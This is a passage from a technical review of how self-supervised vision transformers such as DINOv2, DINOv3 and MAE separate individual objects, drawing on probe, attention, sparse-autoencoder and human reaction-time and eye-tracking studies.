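Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks, and that splitting each vector cleanly into features and binding is a simplifying assumption. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that binding serves the training objective, which they infer from the higher loss.

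### How the signal fades with distance

Singal used the same quadratic probe to examine which pairs it gets right. Singal trained it on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, then measured the probability it gave to pairs on one object at different distances. In both DINOv2 and DINOv3, the probability falls with distance and then levels off, roughly following

$$P(d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

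Here $d$ is the distance in patches, $c$ is the floor, and $\lambda$ is the distance over which the part above the floor shrinks to 37% of its value. For DINOv3 on COCO, $\lambda$ is about 5.5 and $c$ about 0.43. The nearest pairs have an average probability of 0.69. If these are typically 1.5 patches apart, $a$ is about 0.34. Suppose the farther horse's head and rump are 11 patches apart. Then

$$P(11) = 0.34 \times e^{-11/5.5} + 0.43 \approx 0.05 + 0.43 = 0.48.$$

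The probe would therefore be slightly more likely to assign the head and rump to different objects than to the same one. The measured average beyond 15 patches is 0.44.

For same-object pairs on ADE20K, accuracy falls from 97.5% on objects of two to four patches to 61.6% on those of 64 patches or more. The distance between the paired patches explains this drop, since object size made little difference when Singal compared pairs at the same distance.

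The probe correctly separates two objects of the same category 12 to 13 points less often than two of different categories. Matching the pairs by distance or by object size barely changes this gap. On COCO the gap is 10.5 points overall and 27.8 points for objects smaller than 24 patches.

Singal interprets the floor as the part of the signal that follows category, so distant patches still match somewhat because both are "horse". The evidence for this is thin, mainly that the floor and the category gap rise and fall together across four layers of each network, which Singal calls illustrative. The floor is measured only from pairs of patches on the same object, so this measurement can't distinguish patches that match as parts of an individual from patches that match as members of a category.

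The measurements by depth also conflict with the red-car test. If late layers merged individuals into categories, the category gap should be largest there, but in DINOv2 it peaks at 13.5 points halfway through the network and falls to 4.0 at the end. Singal tested only four layers and treats the pattern as preliminary, but it comes from many photographs, while the car test uses constructed images. It is therefore quite uncertain that individuals are separate in the middle layers and merged in the last ones.

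Two of Singal's other tests are relevant to the hidden horse. The probe links a part of an object, such as a mug's handle, to the rest as readily as it links two patches elsewhere on the object. Occlusion makes no clear difference among objects of the same size, which suggests that occlusion itself isn't what makes the farther horse hard. However, most partly hidden objects probably remain in one piece, so this average is weak evidence about an object split in two.

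### What training the probe can add

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how much a probe can learn by itself. Working with a language model, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label unrelated to grammar. A probe that still predicts these labels must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a probe with low selectivity may have used spurious features.

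Their bilinear probe multiplies two vectors through a learned matrix, much as Li and colleagues' quadratic probe does. It reached 89.0% on a real grammatical task and 82.4% on its random control, a gap of 6.6 points. A linear probe for parts of speech did much better, with 97.2% and 71.2%, a gap of 26 points.

Memorisation is less of a risk with photographs than with text, because exact patches rarely recur the way words do. But a probe can still learn general rules from its training pairs, such as "near patches belong together", and apply them to new images. The full quadratic probe for DINOv2-L has a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix in which to store such rules.

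Singal addressed this by repeating the distance test with the quadratic probe, a probe that gives a single weight to the product of each feature with its counterpart, and a small neural network. The probability fell with distance for all three. In DINOv3, the drop between near and far pairs was 0.19, 0.33 and 0.44 respectively. Singal concludes that the decay is a property of the network's features, but its size depends on the probe.

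But all three probes were trained on the same pairs, in which patches of one object are usually closer together than patches of different objects. Any good probe with access to position would learn to give distant pairs a lower probability of belonging to the same object, even if the network linked all the patches of an object equally well. Training on pairs matched by distance would test this better than adding more kinds of probe.

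Singal's cosine baseline doesn't have this problem, because only its threshold is tuned. Its category gap is 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3, less than half that of the trained probe. Singal infers that the probe has found a relation beyond similar features. The probe's larger gap could also come from training, where it could learn to treat patches of the same category as parts of the same object. That rule works for most training pairs but fails for the pairs that matter here, which are patches from different objects of the same category.

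### When MAE comes first and DINO last

One way to avoid these shortcuts is to use objects on which they fail. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained the quadratic probe on images of two identical blobs only 5 to 12 pixels apart, which neither appearance nor category can separate.

Another approach is to do without a trained probe. In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) took pairs of patches on objects of the same category and checked whether the network's attention weights were higher for pairs on the same individual. They matched same-object and different-object pairs by distance and direction. For each pair of patches on one zebra that are three rows and one column apart, for example, the test includes a pair with the same offset on two different zebras. Distance alone gave an AUC (the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher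 than a random different-object pair) of 0.79 before matching and 0.5, which is chance, after it.

| Training | Probe on ADE20K, ViT-L (%) | Probe on identical blobs, ViT-B (%) | Attention on matched COCO pairs, ViT-B (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.6 | 50.1 | 0.5 |
| DINO | not tested | 91.2 | 0.608 |
| Supervised | 84.2 | 95.5 | 0.625 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 91.3 | 0.746 |
| DINOv2 | 90.2 | 98.7 | 0.738 |
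| MAE | 76.3 | 99.0 | 0.765 |

MAE has the lowest score in the test by Li and colleagues and the highest in the other two. Singal also found almost no signal in MAE, with an AUC of 0.54. That is suspiciously low, because colour and position alone should give a higher value. A technical error could explain it, since MAE's encoder shuffles the patches when it hides some of them, and if the probing code didn't account for this, it would attach labels to the wrong patches. Whatever the cause, it seems unsafe to conclude that masked reconstruction prevents binding.

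In the table, DINO's attention barely separates individuals of the same category, even though its clean attention maps and high object-discovery scores started this field. DINOv2 and MAE separate them better, although they are worse at finding a single object without training. An attention map that outlines the foreground is therefore poor evidence that the network distinguishes the objects within it.

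The blob scores need some caution because a probe can learn a lot about position from such simple images. Tartaglini and Lepori tested the same trained probes on scrambled versions of the images, with each patch rotated or the patches within an object rearranged. Accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points but stayed above 81% for every network. They attribute the drop to the broken outlines, although the probes had also not been trained on scrambled images.

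The paper reports attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that respond when an outline continues smoothly from one patch to the next. Disabling five of these heads typically hurt the probe's performance more on whole blobs than on scrambled ones, and the gap was larger than when random heads from the same layers were disabled. This held for at least one layer in most networks, but the main chart shows the most favourable layer for each network, so the evidence is promising rather than conclusive.

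### Heads that attend to a different place for each object

In the matched test, information about which patches belong to the same object appears mainly in attention. Comparing the patches' feature vectors gives AUCs of 0.56 to 0.61 on COCO, while the best attention heads of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and MAE reach 0.74 to 0.77. Sabri and colleagues chose these heads using annotations from 102 photographs and tested them on different photographs.

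To find out what the heads do, they computed the average position that each patch attends to:

$$\mu_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the share of patch $i$'s attention that goes to patch $j$, and $p_j$ is that patch's row and column. If a patch gives half its attention to column 2 and half to column 6, its average column is 4. They call $\mu_i$ the patch's attention address. It need not be the centre of the object.

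In DINOv2, different parts of one person tend to share an address, even when they look as different as a head and a torso. Comparing addresses distinguished parts of the same person from parts of different people with an AUC of 0.935, while comparing feature vectors gave 0.651. Pixel-identical copies of a zebra had separate addresses, and when one copy moved, its address moved with it. This happened in layer 10 of 12, which is again hard to reconcile with the idea that late layers merge identical objects.

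The mechanism seems to depend on position. Averaged over many photographs, the keys in the selected DINOv2 head vary smoothly with row $r$ and column $c$. A query interacts with this pattern to give each place a score of the form

$$F(r,c) = \alpha r + \beta c + \gamma r^2 + \delta c^2 + \epsilon rc.$$

For example, a score of $0.8c - c^2$ is highest at $c = 0.4$, so attention is strongest in a band of the image around that column. Patches on one object tend to have similar coefficients and so attend to the same region, even if they look different.

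A head that split every photograph into left and right might also pass the matched test, because two objects are often on opposite sides. To rule this out, Sabri and colleagues used coefficients from a different photograph, and the result fell close to chance.

They then changed the coefficients directly, giving a patch on one person the coefficients of a patch on another in 215 COCO scenes. The head's attention moved to the second person, and the predicted movement explained 82% of the variation in the actual movement. A random change of the same size left attention mostly where it was. With this control, which the shuffling test at layer 18 lacked, the experiment is good evidence that the coefficients determine where this head attends. Later heads still favoured the original person, so the edit doesn't show that the whole network relies on this head to track individuals.

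This use of position may be connected to the built-in pattern that spoils TokenCut in DINOv2 and DINOv3, because positional structure in the keys would let queries attend to one dog rather than another. The connection is speculative, since the tests used different layers and CLIP does well without a patch-level loss. Removing the pattern and repeating the matched test would be a simple check.

Clustering patches by these coefficients separated objects of the same category much better than clustering DINOv2's final features, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.615 compared with 0.289. This index measures how well two groupings agree, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The score covers only patches that annotators marked as foreground. Sabri and colleagues note that the method still breaks up the background and draws imperfect outlines.

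### Which features belong to which object

Grouping patches is only part of binding. A network also has to represent that the square is blue and the circle red, rather than just that blue, red, a square and a circle are all present. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured this on images of 18 coloured shapes, drawn from 64 possible combinations of colour and shape. If $O$ lists which combinations are present and $Z$ is the network's representation, the binding information is

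$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z),$$

the reduction in uncertainty about $O$ from knowing $Z$. The uncertainty starts at 39.9 bits. With DINOv2-L's class token, their best probe left 20.6 bits, so the token provided about 19.4 bits, or 48.5%. The patch tokens together provided 92.2%.

The class token therefore loses a lot of information about which features go together, and its attention map can't recover this. The high score for the patch tokens is less surprising, because a token over a blue square can contain both "blue" and "square" without the network having to connect distant patches. The score also depends heavily on the choice of probe, as a linear probe recovered only 14.3% from the class token. Huang and colleagues caution that such information may be inaccessible to the network itself.

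In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) report clearer evidence that networks use what they encode about objects, but in CLIP and DINOv2 models fine-tuned to judge whether two shapes were the same. In CLIP, patches attended strongly within their own object in the first six layers, especially layer 3. Attention to the other object rose more slowly and peaked around layer 6, after which nearly all the attention from the objects went to the background. Transplanting the activations for one object's colour or shape from another image could change the network's answer from "different" to "same". DINO did not show this sequence of attention on a harder version of the task. Each object fitted exactly into one patch or a block of four, so the task did not require the networks to find object boundaries.

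### A dictionary of DINOv2's features

Probes can find only what researchers ask about. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, instead trained a sparse autoencoder to find recurring patterns in DINOv2-B's activations on 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. It approximates each token's vector $a$ as

$$a \approx \sum_i z_i d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are 32,000 learned directions, which they call concepts, and about eight of the weights $z_i$ are above zero for a typical token. This reproduces more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

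Fel and colleagues then calculated which concepts contribute most to linear layers trained on different tasks. For semantic segmentation, the top 50 concepts all mark borders, with activity in narrow bands along the edges of things such as animal ears, towers and sea urchin spines. DINOv2 has explicit features for object boundaries, which fits what Caron and colleagues saw in DINO's attention maps. But semantic segmentation needs only the borders between categories, so the result doesn't show whether these concepts also mark the edge where one brown horse overlaps another.

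The important concepts for classification include whole objects, parts of objects, and a stranger kind that Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere". In a photograph of a rabbit, an Elsewhere concept is active across much of the image but not on the rabbit. It disappears when they mask the rabbit out, so it doesn't simply represent grass. A patch of lawn can therefore carry the information that a rabbit is present somewhere else. This separates an object from its surroundings quite directly, but if there were two rabbits, the concept would presumably be inactive on both and so wouldn't distinguish them.

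Some concepts represent position. Three of them indicate the left, right or bottom of the image and are active throughout the dataset. A linear probe can recover a patch's exact location almost perfectly up to layer 8 of 12. In later layers, the information about precise position fades, and what remains lies mostly in two dimensions, roughly horizontal and vertical.

None of the groups of concepts that Fel and colleagues describe stands for an individual object, and their dictionary method would be unlikely to find such a group. Each dictionary entry has to be useful across many photographs, but the farther of two horses in a given photograph appears only in that one. If DINOv2 encoded that horse as "horse" plus a rough location, the dictionary would list the category and the location as separate concepts. The attention heads that Sabri and colleagues studied could still use the location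 to distinguish the two horses.

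## Comparisons with people: grouping, gaze and shape

Annotated masks show where objects are, but not how hard people find it to separate them. Experiments can measure that difficulty and use it to test whether a network's features follow human perception more closely than its accuracy alone would show.

### Two dots on a photograph

In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) asked 72 students to judge whether two dots on a photograph lay on the same object. One dot was always at the centre. The other was about 3 or 6 degrees of visual angle away, either on the same object or on an overlapping one. Each of the 255 COCO photographs therefore had four versions, making 1,020 trials. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, so about 18 people responded to each trial.

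The experiment matched the distances between dots across "same" and "different" trials. Otherwise, participants could have done well by answering "same" whenever the dots were close, a shortcut that also helps probes on ADE20K. The experiment didn't match categories, so if one dot is on a person and the other is on a horse, recognising the two categories is enough to answer.

People were right 90% of the time, with accuracy between 89% and 92% across the four versions, so accuracy is little help in telling which trials were harder. Reaction times varied more. People took longer when the dots lay on parts with different textures, when a dot was near an edge, or when the scene contained several objects of one category. They were faster when both dots lay on one object, as in earlier grouping experiments. Participants had to keep their eyes on the central dot, and both dots appeared a second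 before the photograph, so eye movements and searching for the dots should have added little to these times.

Distance slowed people down only when the dots were on the same object. A common explanation is that attention spreads through the object from the central dot and reaches a near dot sooner. The same-object signal in DINOv2 and DINOv3 also fades with distance. However, the probe made more errors at greater distances, whereas people took longer but were equally good at telling "same" from "different" at both distances. Singal argues that a faithful representation of object identity would link any two patches of an object equally well. This standard may be too strict, since people perceive objects and still show a distance effect.

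### Predicting reaction times

In a first analysis of this experiment, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, predicted reaction times without training anything on human responses. Their algorithm grows a region from the central dot:

1. It adds the patches whose similarity to the central patch exceeds a threshold.
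2. It averages the similarity maps of all the patches in the region, then adds any adjoining patches that exceed the threshold.
3. It lowers the threshold and repeats the second step, for up to 20 steps in all.

The predicted reaction time is the number of steps the region takes to reach the other dot. Predicted times had a correlation of 0.25 with human times using the best DINOv2 features, compared with about 0.1 for two convolutional networks. When the two dots were on different objects, the algorithm reached near dots sooner than far ones, but distance made little difference to people's reaction times.

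The 2026 study replaced this algorithm with a small trained network, the readout, which receives the last-layer features of the two patches under the dots. The readout was trained to predict "same" or "different" on about 30,000 extra trials generated from COCO. It was trained to predict reaction times on 90% of the human trials and tested on the rest, in ten rotations.

| Network | Same/different accuracy (%) | Correlation with human times | Divided by 0.42 |
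|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT-B | 91.9 | 0.348 | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 89.0 | 0.324 | 0.77 |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt-B | 86.7 | 0.321 | 0.76 |
| MAE ViT-B | 80.7 | 0.313 | 0.74 |
| DINO ViT-B | 76.5 | 0.298 | 0.71 |
| Supervised ViT-B, ImageNet-21k | 72.2 | 0.247 | 0.59 |
| Supervised ViT-B, ImageNet | 70.6 | 0.249 | 0.59 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-21k | 67.4 | 0.235 | 0.56 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | 60.0 | 0.197 | 0.47 |

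ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, and the DINOv3 version learned from a DINOv3 transformer. Chance accuracy is 50%.

The last column allows for noise in the human data. When Adeli and colleagues split the participants into two halves, the halves' average times had a correlation of only 0.42. DINOv3's 0.83 therefore means that it predicts one half's times 83% as well as the other half does. The best possible score is higher than the other half's 0.42. If the noise in the two halves is independent, a model that perfectly predicted the underlying average times would have a correlation of about √0.42 = 0.65 with either half, and DINOv3's correlation is a little over half of that.

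DINOv3 predicts more than the "same" or "different" answer, because its correlations within each of the four versions range from 0.32 to 0.43. However, in one of the paper's checks, a linear readout, which can't compare two patches, ranked the nine networks in the same order. Some of the match with people may therefore come from what each dot lies on separately, such as a narrow part or an edge, rather than from grouping.

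Adeli and colleagues also measured how well similarity to the central patch, without a readout, separates its object from the rest of the image. Across the nine networks, this score had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the match to human times, but four of the networks belong to the DINO family, so they are hardly independent cases. Also, most patches outside an object are often background, so a network can score well without separating neighbouring objects of the same category.

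### Why MAE does better here than in the probe study

MAE beats the original DINO on both measures in the table, although Li and colleagues found only a weak same-object signal in MAE. They didn't test the original DINO, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other on that comparison. The studies conflict more clearly on how MAE compares with supervised transformers. MAE scored 7.9 points below a supervised ViT in the probe study, but 8.5 to 10.1 points above the supervised ViTs in the two-dot task.

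The choice of layer is probably part of the reason. Li and colleagues used each network's best layer, which was about 40% of the way through the supervised ViT. Adeli and colleagues used the last layer, where supervised networks are usually worse at locating things. But this doesn't explain MAE's good result. Its best layer in the probe study was near the start, so using the last one should have made its result worse.

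The readouts also differ, since a two-layer network can combine the features of two patches in more ways than the quadratic probe can. But this flexibility can't be the only reason for MAE's lead over DINO, because MAE was already ahead in the 2023 study. That study used only the similarity between patches to separate the object from the rest of the image, with an AUC of 0.85 for MAE's best features and 0.80 for DINO's.

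The test pairs may matter more. The probe study didn't match its pairs for distance, and most of them lay on different objects. MAE beat a baseline of always answering "different" by only 3.7 points in that study, but beat chance by 30.7 points in the two-dot task. The probe study also used the larger ViT-L and may have cut each image into squares before processing it. MAE also did well in the distance-matched attention test on COCO, which makes its poor probe result look like the exception. Running both readouts on the same pairs, networks and layers would show how much each difference contributes.

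### Copying the similarities of a self-supervised network

The networks in the table differ in both training data and loss, so we can't tell from their ranking what makes a network match people more closely. To test one possible cause, Adeli and colleagues retrained the last block of each of the four supervised networks. They combined ImageNet classification with a second loss, similar to Gram anchoring, that trained the network's Gram matrix to match that of DINOv3's ViT-B.

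Accuracy on the two-dot task rose by roughly 8 to 18 points. For the two transformers, the normalised correlation with human times rose from 0.59 to 0.70 and 0.72, about the same as DINO's. Their ImageNet accuracy did not differ from that of copies retrained without the Gram loss. Since only the last block changed, it must have formed the new similarities from information already in the earlier layers. This agrees with the layer-by-layer tests of supervised transformers, whose middle layers still encode a scene's layout.

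As a control, they trained the transformers to match DINOv3's class token instead. The correlations stayed at 0.59 and 0.58, so learning from DINOv3 isn't enough by itself. This control is fairly weak because the readout uses only the last block's patch features, which a loss on the class token doesn't directly train. Matching the Gram matrix of another supervised network would be a better control. The Gram matrix also reflects similarities in texture and category, so the experiment doesn't show that similarities within individual objects caused the improvement.

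### Where people look

In *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) compared the class token's attention with human eye movements. Their main recordings came from 104 people, adults and children with and without autism, who watched a 77-second video made of 12 short clips with human characters. A second set came from 63 adults who watched excerpts from 200 films.

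Yamamoto and colleagues trained 36 small transformers on ImageNet for 300 epochs, six for each combination of training method (DINO or labels) and depth (4, 8 or 12 layers). This makes the comparison unusually well controlled, although the two training recipes still differ in their image distortions as well as in their loss. Each network processed the video one frame at a time, and the peak of each head's attention map served as its gaze position.

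In each 12-layer DINO network, the five best of the 72 heads followed the gaze of adults without autism so closely that a statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.10). The supervised networks matched human gaze much less closely. The DINO result covers only the best heads, not the network's attention as a whole. Deeper networks also have more heads to choose from, which may be one reason they matched people better.

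To see what the heads attend to, Yamamoto and colleagues grouped 144 heads from late layers of the 8- and 12-layer DINO networks by the similarity of their attention maps.

- **Faces:** 24 heads concentrated on a face, usually that of the main character, and matched human gaze best.
- **Whole figures:** 92 heads covered the bodies of people or animals, with sharp outlines.
- **Background:** 28 heads attended mostly to the surroundings.

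The second group of heads resembles the foreground maps that made DINO well known. In a scene with several people, these heads highlight all of them, so the sharp outlines separate people from the background but not necessarily from each other. A face head selects one person, but it marks only the face and doesn't show which body belongs to it.

Much of the match between the model's attention and people's gaze depends on faces. The match was good for dramas with human actors, weaker for animation, and weakest for nature films. The face heads' attention was on faces 92% of the time, compared with 65% for adults' gaze. In one six-second clip of two boys talking, viewers' gaze switched between the boys four times, while the face heads' attention mostly stayed on one boy. A network that processes frames separately cannot use the head and mouth movements that help viewers follow a conversation.

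Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that DINO learns about faces because they are so informative. In a sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, nearly half contained a human or animal face. Knowing whether something is present gives the most information, one bit, when it appears in half of all images, and only 0.47 bits when it appears in a tenth of them. The researchers didn't test this explanation by changing how often faces appear in the training data.

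### Does self-attention only group similar patches?

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in Vision Transformers Performs Perceptual Grouping, Not Attention*, compare these models less favourably with human vision. They argue that the dot product between queries and keys measures similarity, so each attention layer makes similar tokens more alike. They see this as a form of grouping by features such as colour, and distinguish it from human attention, which also depends on goals and on feedback from later stages of processing.

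They tested 11 networks from five families (ViT, DeiT, BEiT, CvT and Swin), but not DINO. All except one of the BEiT networks were trained with labels.

For the grouping test, they made images with rows of shapes that alternated between two groups, such as red and blue. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the average outputs of an attention layer over the two groups, in one feature channel, the grouping index is

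$$\frac{|A_1 - A_2|}{A_1 + A_2}.$$

Averages of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, give an index of 0.2. In the standard ViT, the mean index was above 0.2 in every layer and for every visual feature tested. But a channel that responds to red would have a high index even if no patch exchanged information with another. The index therefore shows that the layer's output differs between the groups, but it does not show that attention grouped the shapes.

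A second test measured whether the networks highlight an item that stands out, such as one red shape among green ones. On 2,514 artificial images, most attention maps found the odd item no more often than chance. On 2,001 photographs, nearly every network gave the odd object less weight than the objects around it, except in the later layers of two BEiT networks.

Yamamoto and colleagues, in contrast, found that DINO's face heads highlighted items with an odd colour, size, shape or orientation. However, they show only five artificial images, and the two studies used different measures. Mehrani and Tsotsos removed the class token and averaged the attention layer's output over all feature channels, which could hide a response to the odd item that appears in only a few channels. Yamamoto and colleagues used the class token's weights in selected groups of heads. Running the larger test on DINO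 with both measures would show whether training or measurement explains the disagreement.

*Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* found that late layers attend increasingly to dissimilar patches, so the broader argument about similarity is only partly right. Similarity in a late layer can also reflect much more than colour or texture. The two-dot results do support a version of the argument, since similarity between learned features correlated with human grouping.

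### Illusory triangles and scrambled objects

Gestalt psychologists proposed that people organise what they see by rules such as continuity and closure, the tendency to complete an interrupted shape. In the Kanizsa illusion, three discs with wedges cut out appear to form the corners of an undrawn triangle. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, found that the activations of some MAE heads separated the illusory triangle from its surroundings when the discs were aligned, but not when they were rotated out of alignment. Grouping patches by colour couldn't produce this, because the inside of the triangle is the same colour as the background.

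MAE also tended to treat convex shapes as figures and concave ones as background, as people do. These demonstrations use a few constructed images and selected heads, so they show that such responses occur but not how common they are. In 1,495 PASCAL photographs, the main direction of variation in the activations separated figures from background in both a transformer and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt) trained to reconstruct hidden regions, so this separation doesn't require self-attention.

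In a broader test, Li, Wen and colleagues scrambled photographs with a program that keeps local textures but changes their arrangement. Each trial showed the original with two scrambled versions, and the task was to pick the odd one out. The networks chose the image whose final features differed most from the other two. The 32 human participants saw the images for 0.8 seconds and had two seconds to answer.

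MAE and CLIP did better than people, while most supervised networks did worse. DINOv2 scored well below MAE and CLIP, and its sensitivity to the scrambling fell in its last few layers. Retraining MAE or CLIP for classification lowered their scores.

Models may pass the test by using a simpler cue than the whole shape. Both scrambled images come from the same program, so they may share visual flaws that the original lacks. The paper also mentions using 10 optimisation steps instead of 100, which could leave more of the program's starting noise in the images. Such flaws would help explain why early layers of supervised networks scored nearly 100%, even though early layers usually respond to local detail. Li, Wen and colleagues describe the link between their test and Gestalt perception as correlational.

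*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using images that all come from the same kind of generator. A visual anagram consists of pieces that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, so a network has to use the arrangement to recognise both. Across 86 networks, neither ImageNet accuracy nor the usual measure of preference for shape over texture fully explained the results. Adeli and colleagues cite this work as evidence that self-supervised transformers are highly sensitive to how parts are arranged. This sensitivity goes beyond matching textures, but a network can recognise an object's shape without separating that object from another of the same kind.

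### Similar behaviour from different mechanisms

A network that predicts human reaction times must contain some information related to what makes a trial hard for people. Failure to predict them can therefore show that a network is a poor model of human grouping, as with the last layer of the supervised ConvNeXt. Successful prediction is harder to interpret, because systems that work differently can produce similar responses.

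The DINOv3 ConvNeXt has no self-attention, yet it predicts human reaction times better than the original DINO transformer does. Good predictions on this task therefore can't show that people group objects by anything like self-attention. In the eye-tracking study, three networks trained on recordings of human gaze matched viewers well in all three kinds of film, but unlike DINO's heads, they didn't pick out the odd items in the artificial images, a test that people find easy.

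People's reaction times also reflect a process that takes longer on some trials, but a vision transformer runs the same layers for every image. The readout then converts the result into a predicted time. The 2023 region-growing algorithm takes more steps on some trials, but its designers added those steps outside the network.

Yamamoto and colleagues compare the class token's queries to feedback in the brain, because the queries influence what the token collects from the patches. But a DINO network cannot receive instructions. Its features for a photograph are the same whether the task is to compare two dots or to count dogs, while people can change what they attend to to suit their goals.

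More specific test images could distinguish some of these explanations. In the scene with two brown horses, a person can see that the farther horse's head and rump belong to one animal, with its middle hidden behind the nearer horse. A network could also answer "same" because both patches look like horse, but it would then wrongly answer "same" for the farther horse's head and the nearer horse's rump. An average over 1,020 mixed trials can't show which method a network uses.
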